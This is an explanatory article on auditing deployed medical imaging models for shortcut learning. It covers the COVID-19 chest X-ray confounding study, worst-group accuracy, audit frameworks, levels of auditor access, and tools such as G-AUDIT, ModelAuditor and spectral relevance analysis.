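# Auditing deployed machine learning models for shortcut learning with limited expert review

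## What a shortcut is and why a deployed model can hide one

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model learns to predict from a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its data. A model meant to recognise a disease may instead recognise the hospital, the scanner or the lettering on the film, and its test scores will be high as long as the cue and the disease appear together. The problem affects models of text, sound and factory sensor data as well as images, though much of the evidence on how to find it comes from medicine. Auditing for shortcuts means trying to establish which cues a model depends on and whether it should.

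The best-known case dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when research groups published many neural networks that appeared to detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined what such networks had learned. Many of the published models were trained on data in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. The researchers reproduced this setup by combining 408 COVID-19 images, which a public repository had gathered from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections, such as lettering, cropping or the way patients stood, then perfectly separated the positive images from the negative ones. The researchers call this worst-case confounding.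 It lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets", as Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

The scores fell sharply on outside data. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, reports them as areas under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The main model scored 0.992 on fresh images from the same two collections but 0.76 on images from a Spanish hospital region, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. A model trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first set, which surprised the researchers because they had expected data from one region to be safer.

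To find the cues, the researchers first drew attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges and the small letters that radiographers place on a film to mark left and right. The researchers then swapped those letters between a positive and a negative image and measured the output in log odds, where 0 is an even chance. With the other image's marker, the negative image's output rose from −13.86, about one chance in a million of COVID-19, to −0.01, about an even chance. The positive image's output fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%, so the marker cannot have been the only cue. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and at most about one swap in 200 moved the output as far. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top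 corners of a negative image also raised the predicted odds, and both effects held up in a random sample of images.

Nine other network designs showed the same fall, so the choice of design is unlikely to explain it. A difference in labelling is also unlikely to, because the fall persisted when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. A model trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and months scored 0.80 on outside data, compared with 0.70 for the original model, despite using about a twentieth of the images. Cropping out the markers did not help. DeGrave interprets this to mean that the images held many redundant shortcuts, and that a model deprived of one shifts to another.

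Later work supports the diagnosis but complicates it a little. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), a follow-up study, used networks that each respond to one type of cue. It found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the cues for which somebody has built a detector. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of chest X-rays and found that models trained on whole images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs left. Anatomy explains some of this, since the heart lies outside the lungs and one of the five conditions was an enlarged heart, but the pattern held for all five. Current general-purpose models use shortcuts too. *Visual concept ranking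 uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model on classifying chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts that mattered most to its answers was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which indicate that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account, which sorts the rules a model might learn by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails when conditions change. The intended rule works in all three cases. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appear at the top right or bottom left. It learns to use position rather than shape,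 so it scores well on new pictures of the same kind but does no better than guessing once the shapes move. Test scores can't distinguish the two rules unless the test pictures place the shapes differently.

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, instead define shortcuts relative to the task. Only some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from the way people collected the data, as with the COVID-19 images. Processing can add more. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* traces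 one to the routine removal of the skull from brain scans before they are given to a model.

The two definitions differ on cues that keep working elsewhere, and DeGrave found some of these. In both COVID-19 datasets, a larger share of the men than of the women had the disease, and a network could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly at either site. A model using sex as a stand-in for infection would therefore pass an outside test. It is hard to call this a shortcut under the first definition until the model fails somewhere, but it already is one under the second. The second definition is more useful to an auditor, so "shortcut" here means a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not part of what the model is meant to recognise.

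Shortcut learning overlaps with several other faults. Random error is the easiest to distinguish because random mistakes are scattered across cases, while a shortcut produces mistakes where the cue and the truth disagree. Distribution shift means that the data in use differ from the training data. A shift often exposes a shortcut by breaking the link between cue and label, but it can also hurt a model without a shortcut, for instance when a new scanner produces blurrier images. A shortcut can also go undetected for years if no shift occurs.

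It is harder to tell whether a shortcut causes demographic bias, meaning error rates that differ by age, sex or race. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many versions of a model, varying how strongly each encoded a patient attribute, and checked whether unfairness rose with the strength of the encoding. Versions of an enlarged-heart model tended to be less fair the more strongly they encoded race (a rank correlation of 0.469). A skin model was also unfair, with much lower sensitivity for acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age made no systematic difference to its fairness. The correlation was −0.177 and just missed significance, so a small effect remains possible, but a shortcut does not look like the main cause.

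Encoding an attribute does not prove that a model uses it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that among models trained on the same X-rays to recognise a healthy chest, those that encoded age more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between age groups (a correlation of 0.82). But when Brown and colleagues compared models trained on different datasets, the same amount of age information accompanied almost perfect fairness in one model and severe unfairness in another. Using age is also appropriate in some diagnoses, because age affects the risk of disease. An auditor who finds that a model encodes a patient's age therefore has a reason to investigate further, but has not shown that the model uses a shortcut.

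### How a model can score 90% and still fail

Average performance hides shortcuts because the cue and the label agree in most cases. The invented counts below describe a model used to detect collapsed lungs in 1,000 chest X-rays. The suspected cue is a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung after diagnosing it.

| Subgroup | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
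| Collapsed lung, drain | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 750 | 698 | 93% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The model is right 900 times out of 1,000, but it misses 30 of the 40 collapsed lungs that nobody has yet treated, where a warning would be most useful. Measuring sensitivity instead of accuracy only partly helps, because the model still catches 162 of the 200 collapsed lungs overall, or 81%.

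The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy. The cases are divided into four groups by label and by whether the cue is present, and the lowest group accuracy is reported, here 25%. A related precaution is to build a test set with four equal-sized groups, as *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) does for drains and collapsed lungs. At the rates in the table, the model's overall accuracy on such a set would fall from 90% to about 73%.

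Worst-group accuracy has three weaknesses in an audit. First, somebody must already suspect the cue and record it correctly for every case. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, relied partly on software to mark which X-rays contained a drain. When they looked at five images themselves, three that the software had marked as having no drain did have one. Five images is a tiny check, but errors at a similar rate would blur any comparison between the groups. Second, the worst group tends to be small, which makes its accuracy uncertain. For example, 10 correct out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 14% to 40%. Third, a low figure does not show that the model relies on the drain, because doctors often leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see.

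Real models show spreads of this kind. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 22,281 chest X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. Its accuracy was 87% overall but ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 subgroups found by an algorithm. Grouping the X-rays by recorded attributes such as age, sex and type of view gave a narrower range, 80% to 94%. The algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups, and in the worst one the model predicted "enlarged" almost every time, so its accuracy there is little more than the share of patients who really had the condition. This is a serious weakness in the model, but it may not be a shortcut.

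### What changes once a model is in use

DeGrave and Janizek could rebuild the models they audited. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they had to, because other researchers had published directions for training their models but not the trained models themselves. Training involves chance, so the same directions can produce different models, and the pair audited hundreds. The auditor of a commercial product wants to know about one particular model and may see only its outputs. Many kinds of attribution map require the model's weights (the numbers set inside the network during training), and an auditor without the training data would not notice if every positive image came from a different place from every negative one.

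Manufacturers' documents seldom supply the missing information. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025, and Bissoto and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 19% of approved devices came with results by age group and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity. These attributes are easier to record than drains, film markers and shoulder positions, which hardly any hospital's database includes.

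Reference labels, the answers against which an auditor scores the model, are also scarcer in use than in development, where research datasets come with labels. In a hospital, the true diagnosis may arrive weeks later, or at another hospital, or never, if a reassuring output means that nobody orders a further test. Doctors follow up the cases that a model flags, so they discover its false alarms sooner than its misses, which cause the harm in the table above.

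A shortcut is hardest to detect when it still works after deployment. If a hospital uses markers, scanners and drains in the same pattern as the training data, the model will score well there, and a check on local cases will show nothing unusual. Geirhos and colleagues' point about stars and moons then applies to the hospital's own patients. The errors fall on the few patients who have the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue. If the hospital buys a new scanner or changes its routine, the errors spread to more patients. Testing at a second hospital is worth doing, but DeGrave warns that it is not enough, because shortcuts such as patient sex can also work there.

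It is unclear how often this has hurt patients. Imaging Technology News reported that at least one of the suspect COVID-19 models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, possibly for research only. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors had a laboratory test. The study provides strong evidence of what models learn from confounded data, but little evidence about harm to patients.

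A hospital cannot assume that the developer has already checked for shortcuts. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's face.) They concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. The 37 papers are themselves about detecting or correcting shortcut learning, so 37 out of 173 is not the rate at which ordinary studies check for it.

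### What software can find and what experts must judge

Software is good at finding patterns that no person would think to look for, but it finds meaningless ones just as readily. The news site ZME Science described models that could identify which clinical site an X-ray came from with 98.2% accuracy, and could also identify the make of the X-ray machine. Neither the site nor the machine is a sign of disease, but either will help predict a diagnosis if one site sees more patients with the disease.

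Whether a regularity is legitimate depends on the task, so no statistic can settle it. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the water in the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's markings the spurious one. In chest X-rays, an image taken from front to back magnifies the heart, so a radiologist judging heart size must account for the direction of the view, and a model may reasonably do the same. A COVID-19 model that treats the direction of the view as a sign of infection is using a shortcut, even though the cue is identical and the correlation might be equally strong. Distinguishing the legitimate use from the shortcut requires someone who knows how hospitals produce these images.

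Such people are few, and they cannot look at everything. DeGrave found that rigorously auditing attribution maps across a whole dataset is "highly labor intensive", and noted that several groups had reported no shortcuts in their COVID-19 models after checking only one to three images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also points to signals that networks exploit but people cannot see. An expert can judge these signals only from the software's description of them.

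In human-in-the-loop audits, software searches thousands of cases and produces a short list of candidate shortcuts, each with examples, and experts decide which ones should not influence the output. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* applies the same idea before training, using software to screen a large collection and select a subset for people to check by hand. The two kinds of work differ greatly in scale. For *Mask of truth*, Sourget and colleagues had 93,203 usable chest X-rays from one Spanish hospital, while a radiology resident assisting them read 75 test images.

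## Scoping the audit and listing suspects from the data

Before using software to search for shortcuts, an auditor has to determine which clinical task the model performs, which harm would matter most, how much access the developer will give, which cases to examine and who will review them. The answers limit which candidate shortcuts the audit can find. The auditor can then make a first list of candidates from the data and from simple tests of the model's outputs.

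### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a five-stage procedure adapted from a general framework for auditing AI systems. Its main example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

The first stage, scoping, defines what the model is for and what it should achieve. For example, a positive result from the hip model leads to admission under an orthopaedic team, which the hospital hopes will lead to faster surgery. The developer writes the statement of intended use, but the hospital has to check that it matches local practice and name the outcomes it would find unacceptable. The harm a shortcut does depends heavily on the intended use. A collapsed-lung model that relies on chest drains can't serve its purpose if it is meant to alert emergency doctors to untreated patients, because a drain is itself a treatment. The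 shortcut would do much less damage if the hospital only wanted to count collapsed lungs in old records.

In the mapping stage, which comes next, the auditors list the people and resources they need, trace how a case passes through the model and the clinic, and write down what could go wrong at each point. They then score each risk for severity and frequency. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The method also allows a score for how easily staff would notice a failure, but the hip audit left it out because staff would have struggled to notice most failures. Liu and colleagues warn that the combined score only ranks risks and that no score means a model is safe. The ranking is still useful when experts are scarce, because it suggests which cues they should review first.

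In the third stage the auditors collect documents, datasets, earlier test results and, if possible, the model. Liu and colleagues give the complete training data low priority, partly because a model's errors on its training cases often have little to do with its errors in use. This advice is reasonable for finding errors but less reasonable for finding shortcuts. A list of the images' sources would have exposed the worst fault of the COVID-19 models. Liu and colleagues do ask developers for a datasheet describing how they collected and processed the data. To help auditors find shortcuts, the datasheet should list the sources separately for each diagnosis.

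Testing consists of reading through the model's errors, comparing subgroups, and altering inputs to see how the output changes. While reading the hip model's errors, the auditors noticed many abnormal bones and joints, for instance from Paget's disease. They then labelled every such hip in the dataset and found that the model's error rate on them was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. They needed the extra labels because the errors alone didn't include the abnormal hips that the model got right. Liu and colleagues also advise confirming such findings in a larger sample, since comparing enough small subgroups will produce some differences by chance.

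The last stage, reflection, is deciding what to do. A developer can retrain the model or change the threshold at which it reports a fracture. A hospital usually can't, but it can add human checks, exclude some patients or stop using the model. It can also remove some cues, for example by standardising where radiographers place the left and right markers. The article is a proposal with a worked example, so it doesn't show how many faults the procedure would catch that a simpler check would miss.

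### Choosing cases and reviewers

Cases from the hospital's own use of the model best represent its current inputs, but many lack reference labels. Where labels are missing, Liu and colleagues suggest using weaker evidence, such as adverse event reports and user feedback, and stating its limits.

A developer's test set usually has labels, but its mix of patients may be unrealistic. In *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening*, the disease was present in 48.8% of the test set, far more than in practice, and the researchers kept that proportion to avoid losing images. Some such enrichment is hard to avoid. Screening mammography detects cancer in only 0.3–0.7% of cases, according to Oakden-Rayner's thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), so 1,000 randomly chosen screens would contain about three to seven detected cancers.

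Enrichment can also introduce the confounding that the audit is meant to find, for example if an auditor takes extra positive cases from a cancer clinic and negative ones from a general clinic. To detect this, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing the features of each subset with those of the whole dataset. The share of patients with a given diagnosis may properly vary with age, for example, but the make of slide scanner should not. This check depends on complete and accurate records. The eye-screening researchers found missing entries and impossible values in theirs, because the screening programme's records were not designed for this kind of analysis.

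The choice of reviewers depends on the question. Deciding whether a lung has collapsed requires a radiologist, but a radiographer, who takes the images, may know more about film markers, patient positioning and each site's habits. Dividing the work this way saves radiologists' time. Liu and colleagues want developers, users and clinical experts to work together, but they leave open who should lead and note that few people have both clinical and computing skills.

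### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built the model and how people use it.

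Black-box access varies in ways that matter for shortcuts, so the table divides it further. Each row adds to the rows above it, except the last, which can be combined with any of them.

| What the auditor has | Methods this adds |
| --- | --- |
| Final answers for past cases | Inspecting errors, comparing subgroups, tracking error rates over time |
| Final answers for new or altered cases | Adding or removing a cue and counting changed answers, simulating changed conditions |
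| Scores as well as answers | Measuring small effects of a cue, grouping cases by score, checking whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Internal activations | Grouping cases by the model's representation, fitting concept directions |
| Weights | Many kinds of attribution map, most ways of making counterfactual images |
| Training data or its documentation | Tracing cues to the way people collected the data, running G-AUDIT on the training set |

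The last row is separate because white-box access typically does not include the training data (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

An auditor who sees only a model's final answers can miss effects that show up in its scores. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the marker on a COVID-19-positive X-ray, the final answer stayed "positive", so an auditor without the scores would have found no effect.

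Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors need more than the ability to run inputs and see outputs. Liu and colleagues think that running new cases through a web portal provides most of the benefit of seeing the code and weights, which companies rarely share. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and says that black-box results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. Liu and colleagues seem to be right when somebody already suspects a cue, since the marker swap needed only scores. Internal access is more valuable when nobody suspects a particular cue, because it lets tools such as *ShortKit-ML* search the model's representation for one.

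### Three ways to find hidden subgroups

A label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case, and a model may fail on one of them without much effect on its overall score. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) calls this hidden stratification and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Liu and colleagues reproduce the results for a collapsed-lung model, whose AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with chest drains and 0.77 for those without. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro describe three techniques for finding such subgroups, which differ greatly in what they require from experts.

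In schema completion, experts list the subgroups beforehand and label every case accordingly. This gives an error rate for each listed subgroup, including those where the model does well. It also takes the most expert time of any technique, because experts must label thousands of cases for distinctions that may not matter. It misses any subgroup that nobody thought to list. A radiologist would probably list small collapses and might list drains, but would be less likely to list the height of the patient's shoulders.

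In error auditing, experts look for features that are more common among the model's wrong predictions than among its right ones. In the previous section's invented example of 1,000 X-rays, undrained collapsed lungs make up 4% of the cases but 30 of the 100 errors, so a reviewer would probably notice them. The experts look at far fewer images, although they need some correct cases for comparison and reference labels to know which predictions were wrong. The technique misses shortcuts that currently give the right answer. The same model was right about 152 collapsed lungs with drains, and nobody reviewing only its errors would see those images. Liu and colleagues sensibly count a correct output as an error if the model clearly used flawed reasoning to reach it, but an auditor has to look beyond the wrong predictions to find such cases.

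In algorithmic measurement, software groups the cases. A common method, k-means, divides them into a chosen number of clusters so that each case is close to the centre of its cluster. Experts then look at a few examples from each cluster with many errors and try to identify what they have in common. This takes the least expert time per case and can reveal a subgroup nobody had thought of, but some clusters will have no clear meaning, and small or subtle subgroups may not form a cluster. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, cautions that simple clustering may work well only on simple datasets.

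*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a further objection to clustering a network's representations. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners, so the representations may not separate cases by the property that causes the errors. This objection is stronger for faults such as image noise than for shortcuts, because a cue that changes the model's output must also change what the model computes internally, though a clustering algorithm may still miss it. More recent grouping methods are designed to do better, and most use the model's internals.

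### G-AUDIT: ranking the attributes on record

Software can also help with the list that schema completion requires. G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in 2025, ranks a dataset's recorded attributes by how easily a model could use them as shortcuts. It extends a method from *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak and Drenkow, 2023). The attributes may describe the patient, such as age and sex, or how the data were collected, such as the clinic, scanner and year.

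For each attribute, the software first calculates its utility, meaning how much it reveals about the label. The measure is mutual information:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left once the attribute A is known. In the invented X-ray example, 200 of the 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, which gives an uncertainty of 0.72 bits. Knowing whether there is a drain lowers it to 0.39 bits. The drain's utility is the difference, 0.33 bits, or about 45% of the original uncertainty. G-AUDIT also corrects for the number of values an attribute can take, because an attribute with many values will partly match the labels by chance.

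The second quantity is detectability, or how well a network can recover the attribute from the input alone. To measure it, the researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute, such as the clinic, from the image. They divide the data into parts and predict each part with a network trained on the others, so that every case contributes to the estimate and no network is tested on its own training cases.

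A network might predict that an X-ray contains a drain by detecting the collapsed lung, which would make the drain look more detectable than it is. Where the disease causes the appearance of the input, as in an X-ray, the researchers therefore train one network on cases with the disease and another on cases without it. The diagnosis is constant within each set, so the network can't use it to predict the attribute. The researchers don't split the data by label where the inputs come before the outcome, as when a model predicts death from a patient's condition, because splitting could create a misleading link between attributes. Suppose that injury and disease both raise the risk of death but are otherwise unrelated. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, even though the two are unrelated among patients in general.

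An attribute is a plausible shortcut only when it both predicts the label and can be read from the input. The day of the week may predict the diagnosis if a specialist clinic runs on Tuesdays, but a model can't exploit it unless Tuesday's images look different. The letters on a film may be easy to read, but learning them doesn't help a model if they occur equally often with and without the disease.

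The scores rank attributes by risk but don't measure how much harm each could cause. To estimate that harm, the researchers add a perfectly detectable artificial cue, such as a watermark, and train models on versions of the data that vary in how often the cue agrees with the label. They then test the models on data where the cue always indicates the wrong label. The fall in AUC gives an approximate upper bound on the harm from a real attribute of the same utility.

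The researchers applied G-AUDIT to skin images, written health records and tables of intensive-care data, and reported subtle biases in all three. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that the attributes with the highest risk in the skin images were image height, width and year of collection. Width can reveal the camera and therefore the clinic, though few reviewers would think to check it. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a dataset from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and regularly placed rulers beside lesions to track their growth.

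The written records were labelled for stigmatising language, such as wording that casts doubt on a patient's credibility. In these records, the doctor's specialty carried the highest risk, ahead of the patient's race and sex for several of the tasks. For the intensive-care task, which was to predict death, the researchers merged or dropped some categories with fewer than 100 patients, including small ethnic groups, so the ranking could have missed a problem confined to one of those groups.

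G-AUDIT can't rank an attribute that nobody has recorded, because both quantities require its value for every case. If the records don't mention rulers, rulers won't appear in the ranking. A high score for image width might still lead a reviewer to compare images from the two clinics and notice the rulers, which is a good reason to show reviewers example images as well as attribute names.

The ranking is also only a list of hypotheses. G-AUDIT never examines the deployed model, so a high score means that a model could learn the attribute from similar data, not that the deployed model did. A legitimate sign of the disease will also score highly on both measures, and experts have to distinguish it from a shortcut. A hospital without the training data can still run G-AUDIT on its own cases to learn which shortcuts could go unnoticed in its local accuracy figures. The analysis applies to every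 model that performs the same task on the same data, so several audits can reuse the results.

The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. ICT&Health presented it as a move from checking finished models to checking the data beforehand, and both news reports say that the researchers expect it to be useful outside healthcare. Neither report quotes anyone from outside the project, so the coverage shows interest in the tool but does not establish that it was independently tested. The FDA took part in the work, but neither report says that the agency requires developers to use the tool.

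### ModelAuditor: simulating changed conditions

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, which tests the model itself. It uses an agent, a language model that can run other software. The user supplies a trained image model and a representative set of labelled images. The agent asks about the clinical task, how serious misses are relative to false alarms, and the equipment and patients the model will meet. Two copies of the language model then propose and criticise performance measures until they agree, using published guidelines as a reference. They choose in the same way from 22 simulated changes, such as different tissue stains, image compression and small rotations. The software applies the chosen changes to a sample of the images (10% by default) and measures how far performance falls. The agent then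 writes a report and answers questions about it.

An audit took 5–10 minutes on a 2024 laptop and cost less than $0.50 in fees for the language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. The fees do not cover the time people spend collecting and labeling the images, answering the agent's questions and checking its conclusions.

Kuhn and Buettner first tried the agent on a leading melanoma classifier, telling it that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The classifier also did best with centred, slightly enlarged lesions, and its confidence scores differed from its accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. The researchers then looked at the training images and found that they were mostly well lit and centred. When they tested the classifier on less tidy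 images from elsewhere, its AUC fell by more than 15%. This supports the agent's general warning, but the new images differed in cropping, lighting, contrast and background all at once, so the test does not show how much each contributed to the fall.

They also trained models for three tasks and tested them on data from other sites: tissue slides from another hospital, chest X-rays from a second large collection, and skin images from Australia after training on images from Vienna. For each task, they retrained the models with image alterations that the agent had recommended, and they report that this recovered 15–25% of the lost performance. The recommended alterations worked better than a standard set, which made the models perform worse on the Australian images than no alterations did.

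These are tests of robustness, and a failure in one of them is not necessarily a shortcut. A classifier that misses melanomas in dim light may have learned that bright images tend to be malignant, or it may have been trained on too few dark ones. An auditor could check whether brightness correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, and whether darkening an image consistently pushes the score towards "benign". The simulated changes also miss many of the best-known shortcuts, such as rulers in skin images. In a debate about skin images that Kuhn and Buettner reproduce, the agent settled on ten changes, including brightness, hue, zoom and blur. All ten alter the whole image, and none adds or removes a ruler. Kuhn and Buettner say that no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete and that hospitals still need to monitor the model in use.

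Much of the judgement remains with the user. The agent's choice of performance measures matched the experts' in every test, but its choice of simulated changes depends on what the user says about the clinic. In the same debate, one copy of the language model proposed only mild image compression because the user had described the images as "roughly the same quality", and the other copy agreed. If that description was wrong, the test was too easy to reveal how the model would handle the clinic's actual images. Someone also has to decide whether a simulated change is realistic, whether the resulting failure would harm patients, and what the hospital should do about it.

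The written report needs checking too. For the melanoma classifier, the agent warned that under typical clinic lighting the model "would miss every third melanoma". At a sensitivity of 0.47 it would miss more than half, and even at the original 0.59 it would miss about two in five.

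## Finding candidates by grouping what the model does

An auditor can group cases by how the model processes them to find candidate shortcuts that G-AUDIT and ModelAuditor would miss. G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes, and ModelAuditor can test only the changes in its catalogue. Suppose a model correctly classifies 1,000 skin images as benign, relying on the lesion in 850 of them and on a sticking plaster beside the lesion in the other 150. Because every answer is right, neither accuracy figures nor a review of errors can separate the two sets. But the calculations inside the model differ, so software that compares those calculations may put most of the 150 images in their own group. A person can then look at a few images from each group and notice the plasters.

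Some methods group the model's internal features instead of the cases. A feature here is a pattern that part of the network responds to, such as a straight edge or a particular colour. Most of these methods need the model's weights or activations.

### Spectral relevance analysis

The best-known method of this type is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. SpRAy groups attribution maps, usually for images of one class at a time, such as horses. If an auditor mixes classes, the groups may just match the classes.

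The software first makes a map for each image using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels. Each pixel's share is called its relevance, and the shares add up to the output. The software then totals the relevance within each cell of a coarse grid, which makes the later comparison less sensitive to tiny shifts.

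Next it compares every pair of maps. A common measure is the cosine distance:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The distance is 0 when two maps spread their relevance in the same proportions. If no relevance is negative, the distance reaches 1 when the maps share no relevant cell. The invented example below uses a four-cell grid. The model relies on a photographer's tag in three of the images and on the horse in the fourth.

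| Image | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Distance from image 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tag at bottom left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 2. Tag at bottom left | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 3. Horse at top right | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 4. Tag at bottom right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.97 |

The software then applies spectral clustering, which links each map to the ones most like it and calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links. If the maps form four well-separated groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is much larger, so the gap suggests how many groups to look for. Finally, a program such as t-SNE or UMAP plots each image as a point, with similar images close together, and a person inspects the groups, starting with any that are far from the rest. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted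 the method to larger collections by making this plot from the output of the spectral step, which the original version had left unused. It also ranked the classes by how cleanly their groups separated, so that a reviewer with hundreds of classes would know where to start.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. SpRAy found four groups among the horse images. The classifier relied on a horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and similar surroundings in another. In the other two, it relied on a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse images. One of these two groups contained portrait-format images and the other landscape-format images, probably because the tag falls in a different part of the map in each format. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's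 output changed from "car" to "horse".

Finding the tag again is weak evidence for SpRAy, because reading individual maps had already exposed it. The shortcut SpRAy found in the aeroplane class is better evidence, because the researchers had missed it when they manually reviewed a neural network's maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of non-square images. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output.

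Comparing relevance maps also reveals groups that are harder to see by comparing the inputs themselves. The supplement to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* groups moments from recorded video games that a network had played. Grouping them by relevance map separated important phases of play more clearly than grouping them by game frame.

### Why maps of the input miss some cues

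SpRAy's main weakness is that its comparisons depend on where a shortcut appears in the image. In image 4 of the table above, the model relies on the same tag as in image 1, but the tag is in another corner, so SpRAy treats image 1 as more like the picture of the horse than like image 4. This is also a problem for rulers in skin images, which can lie at any angle on any side of the lesion, and for changes in brightness, which have no location.

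*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy that uses relevance from inside the network. LRP calculates relevance at every layer on its way back to the pixels. A layer in an image network typically has hundreds of channels, each responding to some pattern wherever it occurs. The software can keep only each channel's highest relevance across the image, which gives one number per channel and discards the location. Two images with rulers in different corners then have similar lists of numbers, because the same channels contributed to both outputs.

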